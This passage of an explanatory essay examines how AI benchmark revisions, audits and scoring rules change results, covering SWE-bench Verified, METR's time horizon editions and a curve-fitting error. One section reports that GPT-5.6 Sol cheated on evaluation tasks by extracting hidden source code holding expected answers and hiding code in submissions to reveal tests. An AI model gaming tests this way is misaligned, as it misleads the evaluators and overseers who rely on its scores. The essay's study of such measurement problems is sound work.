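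If nobody could pass those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already close to that, so the benchmark may explain much of the slowdown. The 82 problems are 59.4% of the 138 that the auditors examined and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The auditors did not examine the other 362 problems, so the 59.4% rate may not hold for the whole benchmark.

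Using such an audit to correct scores would make models look too good. Suppose a model passes exactly those 362 problems and fails the 138 that the auditors examined. The table shows its score if the auditors drop the 82 faulty problems, and then if they also examine the passes and find that the tests accepted some wrong solutions.

| What the auditors correct | Passes | Problems counted | Score |
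|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 362 | 500 | 72.4% |
| 82 faulty problems among the failures | 362 | 418 | 86.6% |
| The same, and 36 wrongly accepted solutions | 326 | 418 | 78.0% |
| The same, and 59 wrongly accepted solutions | 303 | 418 | 72.5% |

An audit limited to failures can only raise this model's score. If the tests had wrongly accepted about one in six of its passes, an audit of both passes and failures would leave the score unchanged.

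The choice of problems can also change the ranking. A second model might also pass 362 problems, including 40 of the 82 faulty ones. Dropping the 82 would remove 40 of its passes, so its score would rise only to 322 out of 418, or 77.0%. The first model, previously tied with it, would then lead by almost ten points because the auditors chose the problems the first model had failed. The new ranking could be fair if the second model passed those 40 by remembering the published solutions, but the auditors would have to look at its passes to find out.

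OpenAI had reason to suspect that models had seen the problems in training, because its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, which indicates that they had seen those problems in training.

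OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified instead of publishing corrected scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of memorisation. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, including overly strict tests.

### Longer tasks and a steeper trend

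Even a benchmark without faults stops being useful once models pass nearly everything in it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has repeatedly faced this problem with its "time horizon" measure. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task in a collection, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Because the horizon measures difficulty by human working time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks much faster.

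In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original task collection with Time Horizon 1.1, mainly to measure stronger models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR also repaired or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat, and it switched to different testing software at the same time.

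*Time horizons in minutes, as METR estimated them in January 2026*

| Model | Original edition | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the model's original estimate of 289 minutes (4 hours and 49 minutes) as a record. When METR tested the model on the original tasks with the new software, the estimate fell by 19 minutes to 270. Changing the tasks then raised it by 50 minutes to 320. Neither difference is reliable, because the 95% interval around the original estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The new edition narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729 minutes.

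The revision's effect on the trend is more important than its effect on any one model. Progress looks faster because estimates fell for the oldest models in the table and rose for newer ones. The time horizon of leading models since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the original edition and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and calls this a natural consequence of changing the collection without rigid selection criteria. A reader who combined old scores for old models with new scores for new ones could mistake part of the revision's effect for an acceleration in AI progress.

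In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already described the new edition as "nearly saturated". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

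METR revised its measurements again on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

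Tasks of this kind are harder to saturate, but they bring back the problems of human grading. To compare next year's designs with those from 2026, METR would need its researchers to score the 2026 designs again as reference points.

Making tasks longer or harder may not keep a benchmark useful for long. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest test of hacking, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The pass rate separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models but can't show how far apart those two are, though the institute could still compare their speed and cost.

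### Three ways to count cheating

A new model's behavior may also make the scoring rule matter much more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic testing software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests.

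Cheating is a form of gaming, so the standard changes only if the evaluator changes how to count it. There are three obvious ways to count it. If a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four, its success rate is 30% with the cheating counted as failure, 70% with it counted as success, and 50% if the evaluator leaves those four tasks out. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ much more:

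| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether the model did the task as instructed, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the figure may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. It also gives a figure about nine times the length of the longest task in the collection, which is no more than 30 hours.

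Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated was not a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The calculation also assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly on hard tasks.

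All three figures also depend on detecting cheating. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check them and decide whether to change the score. An undetected cheating run counts as a success under every rule. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in instructions could change the result.

METR handled this well by keeping its rule and publishing the alternatives beside it. The first figure is the most useful for judging how much work the model can be trusted to do. The possibility that the model could have solved more tasks without cheating also matters when judging whether it is dangerous. For that purpose, METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

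### A mistake in the curve

METR's results can also change when every task and every verdict stays the same, because the time horizon comes from a fitted curve. The curve gives the probability that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the probability of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the h and β that best fit each model's results.

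Until 3 March 2026, the software also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too flat. METR (2026) calls this a mistake and explains that its effect depended on the strength of the model. It raised strong models' horizons and lowered those of weak ones. If a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at 8 hours with β = 1, but at about 9.3 hours with a flatter slope of β = 0.9. If a weak model completes only 20% of two-minute tasks, its curve reaches 50% at 30 seconds with β = 1 and at about 26 seconds with β = 0.9.

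Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The models' outputs amplified its effect but did not cause it. The best models could complete so much of the collection that few failures on long tasks remained to constrain the curve. This shortage of failures also makes the estimates more sensitive to other choices. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

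METR found that improving a model's results can lower its time horizon. When it altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve could become steeper and reach a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. A publisher who sees such a result has good reason to change the formula, but will already know which models the change would help.

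### Rules for a new edition

Waiting to correct a benchmark prolongs its scoring errors and can mislead people who use scores to judge risks. The first version of FrontierMath marked some correct answers wrong for as long as people used it. OpenAI tracks progress in programming as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and that progress could appear to stop if the highest score models can legitimately reach on a benchmark is about 84%. Publishers should therefore correct known errors promptly, as long as they keep the old version so that people can interpret earlier scores.

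Numbering the editions makes it much easier to tell which version a score came from. Epoch still provides the first version of FrontierMath, and METR shows its two editions as separate series. But METR's correction in March changed scores without changing the name, so "Time Horizon 1.1" covers estimates from before and after the fix. The 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 predates it. METR records the correction in a dated log, but a reader who finds the estimate elsewhere won't see the log. A new edition number for every change to the tasks, scoring rule or analysis code would prevent this confusion.

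When a benchmark is revised, older models need new scores too. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new edition, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others needed major changes to the testing software. Epoch announced that it had added new FrontierMath scores for a selection of notable models, according to Backlist's collection of reposts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Publishers can make rescoring easier by storing every answer. If a revision changes only the answer key, they can apply the new key to the stored answers, even if the model no longer exists. If it changes the wording of a problem, they can score the stored answer only under the old edition, because it answers a different question.

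Auditors should examine passes as well as failures, and can do so simply by choosing problems at random. For the imaginary model with 72.4%, 138 problems drawn at random from the 500 would include about 100 passes and 38 failures. Auditing them would take roughly as much effort as OpenAI's audit, and would allow estimates of both wrongful passes and wrongful failures. It would find fewer of the faulty problems that cause good models to fail, so a publisher who mainly wants to repair the benchmark might still examine every failure and add a random sample of passes.

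Publishers can also set some rules before they see any results. METR's rule on cheating was already its standard practice, so nobody could reasonably accuse it of inventing the rule to lower GPT-5.6 Sol's score. It had no similar safeguard for its choice of new tasks. A publisher could commit in advance to a mix of subjects and task lengths, then draw the tasks at random from a larger pool. This can't cover everything, since nobody knows which kinds of task will still challenge models in two years, or how those models will cheat.

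Ideally, the people who decide on a revision would have no stake in the ranking, but all three organisations here have ties to a developer. OpenAI audited a benchmark on which its own models compete, and used one of them to choose the problems. To its credit, it also published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had seen some of the answers. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the post and gave it the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

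Disclosing these ties helps readers judge a revision, but it doesn't remove the temptation to look harder for errors that hurt a favoured model. Hiding the models' names from the auditors would help more. They could judge each disputed problem from its description, its tests and several anonymous solutions, some passing and some failing. They wouldn't learn how the ranking had changed until they had settled every correction.
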